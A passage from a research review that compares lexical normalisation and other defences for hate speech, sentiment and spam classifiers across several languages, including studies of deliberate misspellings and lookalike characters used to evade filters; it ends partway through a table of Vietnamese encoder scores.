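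Large language models can also normalise text. *Exploring Large Language Models' Ability in Text Correction and Restoration* (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 a few worked examples and had them rewrite Vietnamese comments in standard form before hate speech detection. Macro-F1 rose from 66.66% to as much as 68.30%, and Gemini gave the best results.

The gain of 1.64 points is the highest of several results, so a typical gain was probably smaller. Even so, 1.64 points is more than rule-based standardisation gained with any of the three encoders in the ViSoBERT paper, perhaps because a language model can take context into account. Both models are now well behind the best, so a current one might normalise more accurately. But a current model might also classify the comment directly, and a separate rewriting step would then have to improve accuracy enough to justify the extra computation.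 A language model might also soften an insult while tidying the spelling, which would remove the evidence that the classifier needs.

*ViDia2Std* (2026) deals with regional dialect, which overlaps only partly with misspelling, since a dialect word may be correct where the writer lives. It describes a test in which a ready-made sentiment classifier, built on ViSoBERT, labelled dialect sentences before and after a program converted them into standard Vietnamese. Because the classifier was already trained, this test is closer than the framework tests to adding a normaliser to an existing system. Based on how the labels changed for each sentence, the paper concludes that the classifier identified the intended sentiment better after conversion. This makes sense if its training text contained few dialect words, and it suggests that normalisation may be more useful for spellings and words that are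 rare in the training text than for "ko", which an encoder trained on social media already handles well.

### Which tasks and classifiers benefit

Researchers have tested older networks and encoders on hate speech, emotion and spam reviews. On spam reviews, normalisation raised macro-F1 for the older networks but lowered it for the encoders. The table shows the hate speech and emotion scores, with the type of normaliser each team used.

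| Classifier | Normaliser | Hate speech, macro-F1 | Emotion, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-CNN | Neural | 58.17 → 60.74 | 39.69 → 41.00 |
| GRU | Neural | 58.41 → 60.31 | |
| PhoBERT, framework paper | Neural | | 60.76 → 62.72 |
| PhoBERT-large | Rules | 65.14 → 65.41 | 62.55 → 62.71 |
| TwHIN-BERT-large | Rules | 65.23 → 65.68 | 61.12 → 61.28 |
| ViSoBERT | Rules | 68.77 → 68.82 | 65.88 → 65.94 |

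On hate speech, normalisation helped the weakest classifiers most and the strongest least. This fits the idea that normalisation makes up for what a classifier has not learned. Text-CNN has to learn from 24,048 training comments that "ko" and "không" mean the same thing, while ViSoBERT was pretrained on a gigabyte of social media text that contains both spellings.

The pattern is less clear than it looks, because the weak classifiers also had the better normaliser. On emotion, where the framework team used the same normaliser with both models, PhoBERT gained more than Text-CNN in macro-F1 but less in accuracy. The ViSoBERT paper's comparison is cleaner because all three encoders received text standardised by the same rules. Averaged over emotion, hate speech and sentiment, PhoBERT gained 0.27 points, TwHIN-BERT 0.24 and ViSoBERT 0.08. This is the expected order, but the differences are too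 small to be conclusive.

Choosing a better encoder has a much larger effect than normalising the input. In hate speech detection, ViSoBERT on raw comments scored eight points higher than Text-CNN on normalised ones. In emotion classification, ViSoBERT on raw comments scored three points higher than the framework team's PhoBERT on normalised ones. A developer who can replace the classifier should probably do that first, then check whether normalisation helps further.

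It is unclear whether a good neural normaliser would help ViSoBERT. The framework team did not use ViSoBERT as a classifier, the ViSoBERT team normalised only with rules, and Tran and colleagues had no raw comments for comparison. A simple test would be to fine-tune ViSoBERT several times on raw comments and several times on comments normalised by BARTpho, then compare the average scores.

The results differ between tasks partly because some texts had more standard spelling to begin with. The sentiment dataset in the ViSoBERT paper, for example, already had fairly standard spelling, so there was little to normalise. Spam reviews are the clearest case in which the original spelling can itself be useful to a classifier. For hateful spans, neither removing diacritics nor normalising the text changed the scores much, which suggests that the classifiers recognise most of the relevant words however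 they are spelled.

Averages over a whole test set may also hide larger effects on some comments. Many comments contain no non-standard word that matters to the label, so normalising them can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. If the label depended on a non-standard word in one comment out of ten, an overall gain of one point in accuracy could mean a gain of ten points on those comments. Neither the framework paper nor the ViSoBERT paper gives separate scores for comments with many and with few non-standard words, although the published datasets would allow it.

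## Tests with and without normalisation in other languages

In English, as in Vietnamese, lexical normalisation usually changes a classifier's scores only slightly. It made no significant difference to SMS spam filters. It raised a sentiment classifier's macro-F1 by 0.7 points on unseen text overall, but lowered it on text messages. A study of German tweets found gains of up to 25 points, but the largest were in systems that could not recognise many emoticons, and one of the best classifiers gained less than a point. These three comparisons date from 2017 to 2019, and none includes a pre-trained encoder. Two hate speech papers from 2026 apply the same cleaning to every model, so they do not measure its effect.

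### Spam in English text messages

Text messages are short and full of abbreviations, so spam filters for them should benefit from normalisation if any classifier does. In 2016 Almeida and colleagues presented TextExpansion, an online tool that translates slang and abbreviations into standard words. It can also add the possible meanings of each word to a message, or choose the meanings that best fit the context. Silva, Almeida and Yamakami tested these functions separately in *MDLText aplicado na Filtragem Automática de SPIM e SMS Spam* (2018).

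Their dataset, the SMS Spam Collection, contains 4,827 legitimate messages and 747 spam messages. (The paper swaps the two counts, but its accuracy scores fit only the order given here.) Normalisation reduced the number of distinct words from 8,706 to 7,223. The median message length rose from 11 words to 12 because some abbreviations expand into several words. Silva and colleagues lower-cased and tokenised the raw and normalised messages in the same way, so the two versions differed only in lexical normalisation.

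They scored each filter with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which suits classes of very different sizes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of spam messages caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of legitimate messages let through and FP the number blocked. A perfect filter has an MCC of 1, and random guessing gives about 0. The table shows the results of five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. MDLText, the team's own method, chooses the class whose training messages allow the shortest description of a new message.

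| Classifier | MCC, raw | MCC, normalised | Spam caught, raw | Spam caught, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | 0.931 | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| MDLText | 0.925 | 0.924 | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Naive Bayes (multinomial) | 0.919 | 0.920 | 93.6% | 93.0% |
| Naive Bayes (Bernoulli) | 0.917 | 0.911 | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.905 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.867 | 0.839 | 87.0% | 84.1% |
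| Rocchio | 0.856 | 0.860 | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.781 | 0.830 | 64.8% | 72.2% |

Normalisation raised MCC for only five of the eight methods, and for three of those by 0.001, although the paper describes it as improving almost all of them. With normalisation, the support vector machine, the best of the eight, caught about two more of the 747 spam messages.

The nearest-neighbour classifier gained most from normalisation, catching about 55 more spam messages. It labels a message by finding the most similar messages in the training set, and two 11-word messages may share few words, so a single extra match can matter. However, the classifier was erratic. Its MCC fell to 0.540 when the tool chose word meanings from context, although the vocabulary was almost the same size as after plain normalisation.

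Silva and colleagues tested significance by ranking the raw text and the tool's three outputs for each classifier and comparing the average ranks. A difference of at least 1.545 ranks counted as significant. The published scores give average ranks of 1.75 for raw text and 1.69 for normalised text, a difference of only 0.06. Adding every possible meaning was significantly worse than plain normalisation. With only eight classifiers and one dataset, the test could easily have missed a small benefit from normalisation, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

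They also simulated a filter that learns as it is used. It started with 20% of the messages, classified the rest one at a time and updated itself after each mistake. Removing spelling variation raised MCC for only three of the eight classifiers in this test, lowered it for four and did not change it for one, even though it should be most useful when there are few training examples. The average change was −0.012, mostly because of large losses by the two weakest classifiers.

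Silva's master's thesis on the same approach, *Normalização textual e indexação semântica aplicadas da filtragem de SMS spam*, concluded that it can improve spam filtering. But the approach standardises words and also adds new ones from semantic dictionaries, so the conclusion doesn't show that lexical normalisation alone helps.

### Sentiment in English tweets, blogs and text messages

Van Hee, Van de Kauter and colleagues (2017), in *Noise or music?*, asked whether normalisation helps a classifier label messages as positive, negative or neutral. Their normaliser treats the task as translation. It first translates whole words, to handle common abbreviations such as "lol", and then pairs of letters, to correct spellings that were not in its training data. They trained it on hand-normalised online text containing about 60,000 words and punctuation marks.

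On 100 tweets, the normaliser made 40% of the necessary changes, and 86% of the changes it made were correct. An alternative version that translated single letters made 41% of them, but only 61% of its changes were correct, so the team rejected it. The version they kept wrongly changed the hashtag "#Illini" to "#I willini", and in the text message "But i noe she not free on wed" it deleted "she" and failed to correct "noe" (know).

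The classifier was a support vector machine that used words, letter sequences, parts of speech, lists of positive and negative words, and counts of features such as repeated letters. The team trained it on 11,338 tweets, once with raw text and once with normalised text. For each version, a search program chose the best combination of features and settings.

In cross-validation on the training tweets, normalisation lowered macro-F1 from 75.29% to 74.17%. On 8,987 unseen messages, it raised macro-F1 from 68.23% to 68.90%. The result on unseen messages is better evidence because the search program chose settings that did well in cross-validation. The table shows macro-F1 for each type of unseen message.

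| Test text | Messages | Raw | Normalised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets from 2013 | 3,813 | 66.89 | 68.26 | +1.37 |
| Tweets from 2014 | 1,853 | 65.73 | 67.37 | +1.64 |
| Sarcastic tweets | 86 | 46.38 | 50.42 | +4.04 |
| Blog posts | 1,142 | 68.63 | 69.67 | +1.04 |
| Text messages | 2,093 | 71.57 | 70.31 | −1.26 |
| All | 8,987 | 68.23 | 68.90 | +0.67 |

Van Hee and colleagues report that the overall gain is significant (p < 0.001), but their test overstates the certainty. They drew 5,000 random samples from the test messages, calculated both models' macro-F1 on each, and ran a t-test on the 5,000 pairs of scores. A t-test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these all come from the same 8,987 messages, so drawing enough samples would make almost any difference significant.

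Accuracy rose by 0.68 points, or about 61 messages. That gain could be due to chance, depending on how many labels changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper does not report. If 700 labels changed in this way, a net gain of 61 would be about 2.3 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be chance, but if 2,000 did, it would be only 1.4, which could easily be chance.

The lower score on text messages is surprising because they were the noisiest of these texts. The normaliser was about as accurate on a sample of 50 text messages as on tweets, so it had not simply failed on unfamiliar material. Van Hee and colleagues suggest that a model trained on raw text fits such noisy messages better. By contrast, the abstract of *On Evaluating the Contribution of Text Normalisation Techniques to Sentiment Analysis* (2017) reports that lexical normalisation improved average F1 in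 sentiment analysis by more than 2.6% on the most informal web texts. A text's informality therefore does not reliably predict whether normalising it will help.

Van Hee and colleagues expected normalisation to help by reducing the number of different word forms and matching more words to the sentiment lists. But the number of distinct words and short word sequences rose from 53,458 to 54,326, partly because expanding "btw" to "by the way" creates new sequences. The share of sentiment-list words found in the tweets rose by only 0.22%. Most of the non-standard words were grammatical words, as in "wiv u" for "with you", while people usually spelled emotional words correctly.

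### Sentiment in German tweets

The largest reported gains come from Sidarenka's doctoral thesis, *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019), which tested 16 sentiment classifiers on two collections of German tweets, PotTS and SB10k, with and without normalisation. The normaliser standardises features particular to Twitter, corrects spelling and replaces slang. Only the last two steps are lexical normalisation.

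Sidarenka's macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for positive and negative tweets and leaves out neutral ones. The table shows it for five of the classifiers. The word-list system counts positive and negative words. The Baziotis system is a neural network by other researchers. The attention networks are two versions of Sidarenka's own design, which gives extra weight to words from a sentiment list.

| Classifier | PotTS, raw → normalised | SB10k, raw → normalised |
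|---|---|---|
| Word list (Hu and Liu) | 38 → 62 | 34 → 42 |
| Support vector machine (Mohammad) | 66.8 → 67.4 | 56.1 → 56.4 |
| Neural network (Baziotis) | 47 → 66 | 51 → 53 |
| Attention network, version 1 | 60 → 69 | 41 → 55 |
| Attention network, version 2 | 53 → 65 | 45 → 55 |

On PotTS, normalisation raised the scores of five word-list systems by 15 to 25 points. Sidarenka traced most of this gain to emoticons. The tweets contained many variants of the same emoticon, but the word list included only the standardised forms, so the systems missed the others. Most of the gain from cleaning in the Vietnamese experiments on a simple emotion classifier also came from emoji and emoticons.

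The support vector machine gained only 0.6 points on PotTS and 0.3 on SB10k, yet on raw text it was the best of the 16 on both collections. It used sequences of letters as well as whole words, which probably helped, since a misspelled word still shares many letter sequences with the correct one.

Another classifier's apparent 20-point gain on SB10k may come from a copying error. Its listed precision and F1 on raw text are identical to a word-list system's for all three classes.

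To find out which part of the normaliser mattered, Sidarenka reran the first attention network with each part switched off in turn. The last row of the table comes from the earlier experiment without any normalisation.

| Part switched off | PotTS macro-F1 | PotTS accuracy | SB10k macro-F1 | SB10k accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 73 | 55 | 73 |
| Twitter features | 56 | 54 | 43 | 55 |
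| Spelling correction | 59 | 69 | 48 | 70 |
| Slang replacement | 48 | 64 | 46 | 70 |
| All three | 60 | 58 | 41 | 27 |

Taken at face value, the two lexical parts add 7 to 21 points of macro-F1, far more than in any reliable Vietnamese or English result. But on PotTS, switching off slang replacement alone lowered the score by 21 points, while switching off every part lowered it by only 9. The parts may interact, but a more likely explanation is that the network's scores vary widely between training runs. On SB10k without normalisation, the network recognised only 1% of neutral tweets, which suggests that training had failed. Since every score fell when a lexical part was missing, those parts probably helped this network, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

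Sidarenka concludes that normalisation brought "significant improvements for all tested methods", but reports no significance test for this comparison. On SB10k, three of the 16 classifiers scored the same with and without normalisation, because they gave nearly every tweet the most common label.

### Normalisation and general cleaning

Sperduti and Moreo note that many industrial systems correct spelling first. Researchers often do the same without testing whether it helps, and they may combine it with other steps, such as converting text to lower case, deleting web links or removing stopwords (very common words like "the").

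Widiyastuti, Ariyanto and colleagues (2026) compared hate speech classifiers on 13,130 Indonesian tweets in *A Comparative Study of PyCaret AutoML and CNN-BiLSTM*. They converted the tweets to lower case, removed links, user names and stopwords, and replaced slang and typos using a dictionary supplied with the dataset. A neural network then reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for a random forest, the best of the older methods. Every model received the same cleaned text, so the comparison between models is fair but does not show whether the dictionary improved accuracy. Widiyastuti and colleagues say the dictionary helps by reducing the number of different word forms, which is plausible but untested.

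One more run of each model, with the slang dictionary switched off and the other steps left on, would measure the effect. The result would be useful because English is a poor guide to Indonesian or Turkish. In the collections that Buaphet and colleagues used, the share of words that needed changing was more than five times as high in both languages as in English, so normalisation could raise or lower accuracy more in those languages.

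Comparing the fully cleaned text with the raw text would not show whether each step helps, because the steps may have opposite effects. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing stopwords harmed SMS spam filters, while stemming, which reduces words to their roots, helped slightly. A useful slang dictionary could appear worthless if the same program also removed stopwords.

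In *Enhanced Short Message Service Spam Filtering System*, Adebayo, Erihri and colleagues (2021) normalised and expanded text messages, then used feature selection to keep only the most informative words. They ran a significance test, but not on the effect of normalisation. They concluded that adding feature selection improved the filters.

"Normalisation" sometimes has a different meaning. In Abusaqer and Saquer's *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), "text normalization" means removing extra spaces, handling special characters and making the Unicode encoding consistent. The paper also describes converting the text to lower case while preserving "certain capitalization structures", but doesn't explain how it does both. It doesn't test lexical normalisation, since it neither corrects slang nor compares raw text with cleaned text.

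### Evidence from tagging and parsing

Researchers often justify normalisation by listing the tasks it improves. Buaphet and colleagues' list includes part-of-speech tagging, two kinds of parsing, finding names, translation, intent classification and sentiment analysis. Only the last two normally assign one label to a whole text. Tagging labels every word as a noun, verb and so on, and parsing identifies how each word relates to the others.

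How much normalisation improves tagging does not show how much it will improve classification. In the invented message "c u tmrw, love this song", a tagger has to label "c", "u" and "tmrw", so correcting them could improve three labels. A sentiment classifier needs only "love", which is already spelled correctly, so the same corrections may change nothing. In "i h8 this song", correcting "h8" to "hate" can directly fix only one of the tagger's four labels, but it may determine the classifier's answer.

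The two kinds of task also depend on different words. A parser relies heavily on grammatical words such as "with" and "you", which were the words most often misspelled in the tweets Van Hee and colleagues studied. Correcting them could improve parsing a great deal but barely help sentiment analysis. Even for parsing, little is known about which kinds of replacement have the most effect, according to the abstract of *An In-depth Analysis of the Effect of Lexical Normalization*.

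Normalisation can also remove information that a classifier needs but a parser does not. In their course slides *GATE and Social Media*, Derczynski and Bontcheva explain that taggers and parsers need a normalised version of each word to work well, but that capitals, repeated letters and repeated exclamation marks often convey strong sentiment.

Better tagging could still help a classifier that uses grammatical information, as Van Hee and colleagues' classifier did. But their tagger was already designed for Twitter, so it had less to gain from normalised text. Their parser was not designed for Twitter, but the search program made almost no use of its output. The best models for raw text included none of the parser's features, and only about 29% of the best models for normalised text included any, all of one type. The pre-trained encoders described earlier take word pieces as input and need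 no separate tagger or parser, so they cannot benefit from better tagging or parsing.

Sidarenka also tested a task that combines aspects of both: marking the words that express an opinion, the person who holds it and its target. Normalisation improved the results by up to 4%, much less than the largest gains in labelling whole tweets. This suggests that word-by-word tasks don't always benefit more, although the largest whole-tweet gains came mainly from standardising emoticons.

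## Deliberate misspelling in hate speech and spam

People who want to get abuse or spam past a filter misspell the words most likely to trigger it, which lowers a classifier's accuracy more than random typos do. In a 2019 test, one well-chosen letter change per sentence cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%. Correcting the words before classification recovered about two-thirds of the loss, but a similar corrector recovered much less against a stronger attack. Some newer language models rarely miss simply disguised English words, but altered Chinese characters still misled models tested in 2026.

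### How chosen misspellings differ from accidents

Someone trying to avoid a filter misspells the words that would trigger it, whereas accidental typos can fall on any word. If the filter blocks one spelling, they can try another, so a filter's accuracy on known misspellings may overstate its accuracy on new ones.

Spammers and people who post hate speech commonly disguise their text by rearranging or dropping letters, joining or splitting words, or replacing letters with digits or similar-looking characters from another alphabet. These disguises work because people can still understand the text.

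In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether altering the words that decide a post's label harms classification more than altering other words. They had 12 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, label Chinese posts as hostile, abusive, benign or dependent on context. They marked the deciding words in each post, then altered characters in those words, in the rest of the post, or in both. Some alterations split a character into its visible components, and others replaced components with similar symbols from other scripts.

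| Text altered | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions that stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Other words only | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |

Altering the deciding words reduced accuracy about twice as much as altering the others, although a similar number of characters were changed. When both were altered, the share of harmful posts that the models missed rose by 12.5 percentage points. Human annotators identified the original character from its altered form 99% of the time.

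Across all three conditions, 24.3% of the models' correct decisions became wrong, but accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, so many wrong decisions must also have become correct. Some of these changes probably reflect unstable classifications of borderline posts, on which the annotators also often disagreed at first.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 3,728 short English test cases, includes the best-known test of disguised hate speech. Its 29 functional tests each check one ability. Eighteen contain hateful statements, and 11 contain harmless ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Röttger and colleagues chose the abilities after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate.

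Five of the tests cover spelling. The table shows the percentage of hateful cases that four classifiers caught. Two are BERT models fine-tuned on different collections of tweets, each named here after the researchers who compiled its collection. The other two are the commercial services Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and SiftNinja, from Two Hat. The last row, calculated from the published scores, combines the 13 other tests of hateful text.

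| Alteration | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Letters missing | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces between words missing | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Spaces added between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Digits or symbols for letters | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| Other hateful text | 83.5 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 7.2 |

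Perspective caught 76% of the 760 misspelled cases, 19 points less than its rate on the other hateful text. The BERT models caught 57% and 47%, drops of 26 to 27 points. These differences are approximate because the misspelled and other cases are not matched pairs. SiftNinja missed nearly everything, so its scores are of little use for measuring the effect of misspelling.

All of HateCheck's misspelled cases are hateful, so a program that labels everything "hateful" would score 100% on them. Perspective tended to over-label, and flagged 52% of HateCheck's harmless cases as hateful.

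These scores date from December 2020 and January 2021. Perspective is still running, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will close after December 31, 2026. In February, Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests to use it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses the closure's lessons for research, where Perspective has been a common measuring tool. Once it closes, researchers will be unable to rerun HateCheck on it.

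Newer models vary widely on the same tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives HateCheck error rates for three open language models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. When digits or symbols replaced letters, Llama-3 missed 5.9% of hateful cases, Flan-T5 22.2% and Mistral 27.0%. With added spaces, they missed 7.8%, 24.8% and 33.0% respectively. Perspective had missed 31.8% and 26.0% on these two tests. But Llama-3 also labelled as hateful 94% of the statements that quote hate to condemn it, so its low miss rate partly reflects a tendency to label text as hateful.

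Similar tests exist for other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and adapts the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese script. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to Vietnamese, but its descriptions conflict on whether the Vietnamese set includes altered spellings. It probably does not, because it has 22 tests and the spelling tests are numbered from 23.

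### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Normalisation is an obvious defence, since the classifier then receives the corrected word instead of the misspelling. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested it in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, using a BERT model they had fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative.

Their attacking program could add, drop or replace one letter inside a word, or swap two neighbouring letters. It did not change the first or last letter of a word, and it skipped very common words and words shorter than four letters. It tried every permitted change until one made the classifier give the wrong answer. Real writers can rarely test so many versions, so this is close to a worst case. The sentiment was still clear to people in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had misled the classifier.

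One deliberate spelling change lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two lowered it to 24.6%. By comparison, random single-letter errors lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews by 15 to 19 points in Moradi and Samwald's experiment.

The defence was a neural network that predicts the correct form of each word from its letters and the surrounding words. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. Swapping inner letters, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful", therefore has no effect. Pruthi and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct reviews that they had deliberately misspelled.

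With the best version of this recogniser, accuracy under a one-letter attack was 75.0%. The share of loss recovered is therefore

(75.0 − 45.8) / (90.3 − 45.8) = 65.6%

With two changes, accuracy was 68.0% and the share was almost the same, at 66.1%. The recogniser also made some mistakes on unaltered reviews, lowering accuracy on them from 90.3% to 88.3%.

### Why fewer word errors may not mean more protection

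The recogniser had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling words outside it: leaving them unchanged, replacing them with the neutral word "a", or passing them to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary. The second recogniser made the fewest errors, but the neutral word gave the best protection.

They explain this with a measure called *sensitivity*. For a sentence with n possible alterations,

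sensitivity = number of different inputs the classifier receives / n

averaged over many sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can misspell a word in ten ways and the recogniser corrects seven of them. If it leaves the other three unchanged, the classifier can receive four different versions of the sentence, so the sensitivity is 40%. If it replaces all three with "a", there are only two versions and the sensitivity is 20%. The recogniser makes three errors either way, but the attacker has one wrong version to exploit instead of three.

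| Treatment of unrecognised words | Wrong words | Sensitivity | Accuracy, no attack | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Use second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |

The accuracies under attack are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews. If so, the neutral word's two-point advantage over the second recogniser amounts to four reviews and could be chance. The neutral word's advantage over leaving words unchanged is larger, at 7 to 9.5 points, and is better evidence that sensitivity matters, since the two methods made almost equally many word errors.

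The neutral word can also lower accuracy on unaltered text. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.0% because the recogniser wrongly changed some correctly spelled names. In this task, leaving unrecognised words alone caused no such loss, and after two letter changes it was only one point less accurate than using the neutral word.

### Robust encodings

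Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, gave the attacker more freedom by allowing one letter change inside every word. Even the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 possible versions. BERT's average accuracy over six classification tasks fell from 86.2% to 6.6%. A recogniser of the kind Pruthi and colleagues had built raised it to only 35.3%, recovering 36% of the loss.

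Jones and colleagues' alternative gives the same code to words that an attacker could make look alike, without trying to find the intended word. BERT then learns from the codes instead of the original words. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", so the program may group them and use the group's most common member, "at", as the code for all three. The classifier then receives "at" whether the writer typed "at", "abet" or "aet".

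The difficulty is deciding how much to merge. If every word had the same code, no misspelling could change the result, but the classifier would learn nothing. If every word had its own code, the classifier would keep all its information, but an attacker could easily move a word from one code to another. Jones and colleagues call resistance to misspelling *stability* and the preservation of distinctions *fidelity*:

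stability = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)|

fidelity = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖²

Here ρ(w) is how often word w occurs, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that its permitted misspellings can receive. The vector v(w) is unique to the word, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average vector of its group. Merging a rare word with a common one lowers fidelity only a little, because the average stays close to the common word's vector, whereas merging two common words lowers it much more. The program starts with each word in its own group and keeps merging groups while this improves a weighted sum of fidelity (0.3) and stability (0.7).

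The table gives average accuracy over the six tasks. In the last column, a text counts as correct only if the classifier labels every permitted misspelling of it correctly. Jones and colleagues could check this for their own method because most texts have only a few possible encodings.

| System | Unaltered text | Text altered by the attacker | All permitted misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | |
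| BERT with word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | |
| BERT with maximum stability | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| BERT with balanced groups | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The balanced version recovered 84% of the loss, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many texts people disguise. If p is the share of texts under attack, the losses and gains are equal when

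10.1 × (1 − p) = (73.4 − 6.6) × p

which gives p = 13%. Below that share, plain BERT would be right more often overall, assuming that every mistake matters equally and that attackers are as thorough as this program. A filter for ordinary comments may never reach 13%, while one for spam might.

Jones and colleagues tested only English. Their method could reduce accuracy more in Vietnamese, where many pairs of common words differ in a single marked letter, such as "bán" (sell) and "bạn" (friend). If the attacker could replace one marked letter with another, the program would have to merge such pairs or be less stable. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Pruthi and colleagues tested hate speech or spam detection, so the percentages may not apply to either.

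### Lookalike characters

The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different Unicode numbers, so a word containing the Cyrillic letter does not match its ordinary spelling. Unicode normalisation does not convert one to the other, because they are different characters. A filter needs a separate table that maps each lookalike to one standard character, such as the one published by the Unicode Consortium.

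Lookalike mapping has the same trade-off as robust encodings, except that it merges characters instead of words. A table limited to nearly identical characters loses little information in English, but applying it to all Cyrillic letters would garble Russian. One solution is to apply it only to words that mix alphabets.

A broader table might treat accented letters as disguised plain ones and turn "ủ" into "u". That would catch some disguised English words, but it would also strip the diacritics from Vietnamese text, which lowered the scores of both PhoBERT and ViSoBERT on hate speech by several points. A filter for Vietnamese should therefore map foreign lookalikes but keep Vietnamese diacritics.

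Such mapping is still needed with language models. Given the posts as text, the models in Wang and colleagues' test had more trouble with symbols from other scripts than with Chinese components. On a smaller, balanced set of posts, they kept 76.2% of their correct decisions with the foreign symbols and 83.6% with the components. Warning them about disguised characters raised these figures by only 1.4 and 1.0 points.

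Showing the models the text as an image helped them with foreign symbols but made split characters harder to handle. The image test covered only the ten models that accept images, so the comparison is not exact. Wang and colleagues did not test a normaliser. They advise against treating unusual characters as a sign of abuse, because dialect, creative typography and ordinary mistakes can look just as irregular.

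### Evidence from deployed filters

Companies publish little about how their filters handle disguised words, with Gmail the main exception. According to Google's *improving text classification* (2023), spammers use lookalike and invisible characters to evade its classifiers. RETVec replaced the component of Gmail's spam classifier that turns words into vectors. Google reports that this change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's specialised processors by 83%.

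Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained RETVec on words from 157 languages to give a word and its misspelled forms similar vectors, without rewriting the text. Its input is the Unicode number of each character, so it needs no fixed vocabulary. Like a robust encoding, it makes different spellings look similar to the classifier, but not necessarily identical. Bursztein and colleagues report that classifiers using RETVec were up to 15% more resilient than others when 20% of words contained typos.

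The Gmail figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. A detection rate can rise by 38% only if it starts below about 72%, so the figure probably describes one classifier or a difficult subset of spam, not everything Gmail blocks. Google does not give the original rates or say how much of the improvement came from disguised words. The result supports building tolerance for misspelling into a classifier, but does not show whether a normaliser would have worked as well.

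The best evidence on hate speech comes from an outside audit, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), which tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, in 2024. In a review of 1,086 hateful texts that the services had missed, spelling variation explained 0% to 3% of each service's misses, while hate expressed indirectly, without slurs or other explicit terms, explained 19% to 28%.

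Hartmann and colleagues conclude that spelling causes these services fewer problems than indirect hate does. However, their figures are shares of all misses, not miss rates for misspelled posts. If few of the test texts contained disguised words, a service could miss most of those texts and they would still make up almost none of its misses. One of the two datasets the sample draws on is machine-generated, and may contain fewer disguised words than posts by people trying to avoid a filter.

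## Other ways to make classifiers cope with irregular spelling

Developers can also adapt the classifier to irregular spelling instead of normalising the text. For social media posts, replacing a general encoder with one pre-trained on such posts raised scores by 1.5 to 3.6 points, while normalising the general encoder's input with rules or dictionaries added at most 0.4 points. Training on misspelled copies of the training texts helps mainly against errors like those in the copies. Against deliberate misspelling, it recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy, whereas correcting the words before classification recovered between a third and two-thirds. Few studies compare normalisation with these methods on the same data.

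### Pre-training on informal text

To build ViSoBERT, Nguyen and colleagues collected Vietnamese comments posted on Facebook and YouTube between 2016 and 2022 and on TikTok between 2020 and 2022. They removed comments with links and repetitive spam but kept the emoji, which left 1 GB of text. They also built the tokeniser from these comments. Pre-training took about three days on two consumer graphics cards and produced an encoder with 97 million parameters.

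The table shows macro-F1 on raw text for ViSoBERT and five other encoders, after fine-tuning on each task.

| Encoder | Pre-training text | Emotion | Hate speech | Sentiment | Spam reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoBERT-base | Vietnamese news and Wikipedia | 61.41 | 65.01 | 75.52 | 76.18 |
| PhoBERT-large | Vietnamese news and Wikipedia | 62.55 | 65.14 | 76.22 | 76.88 |
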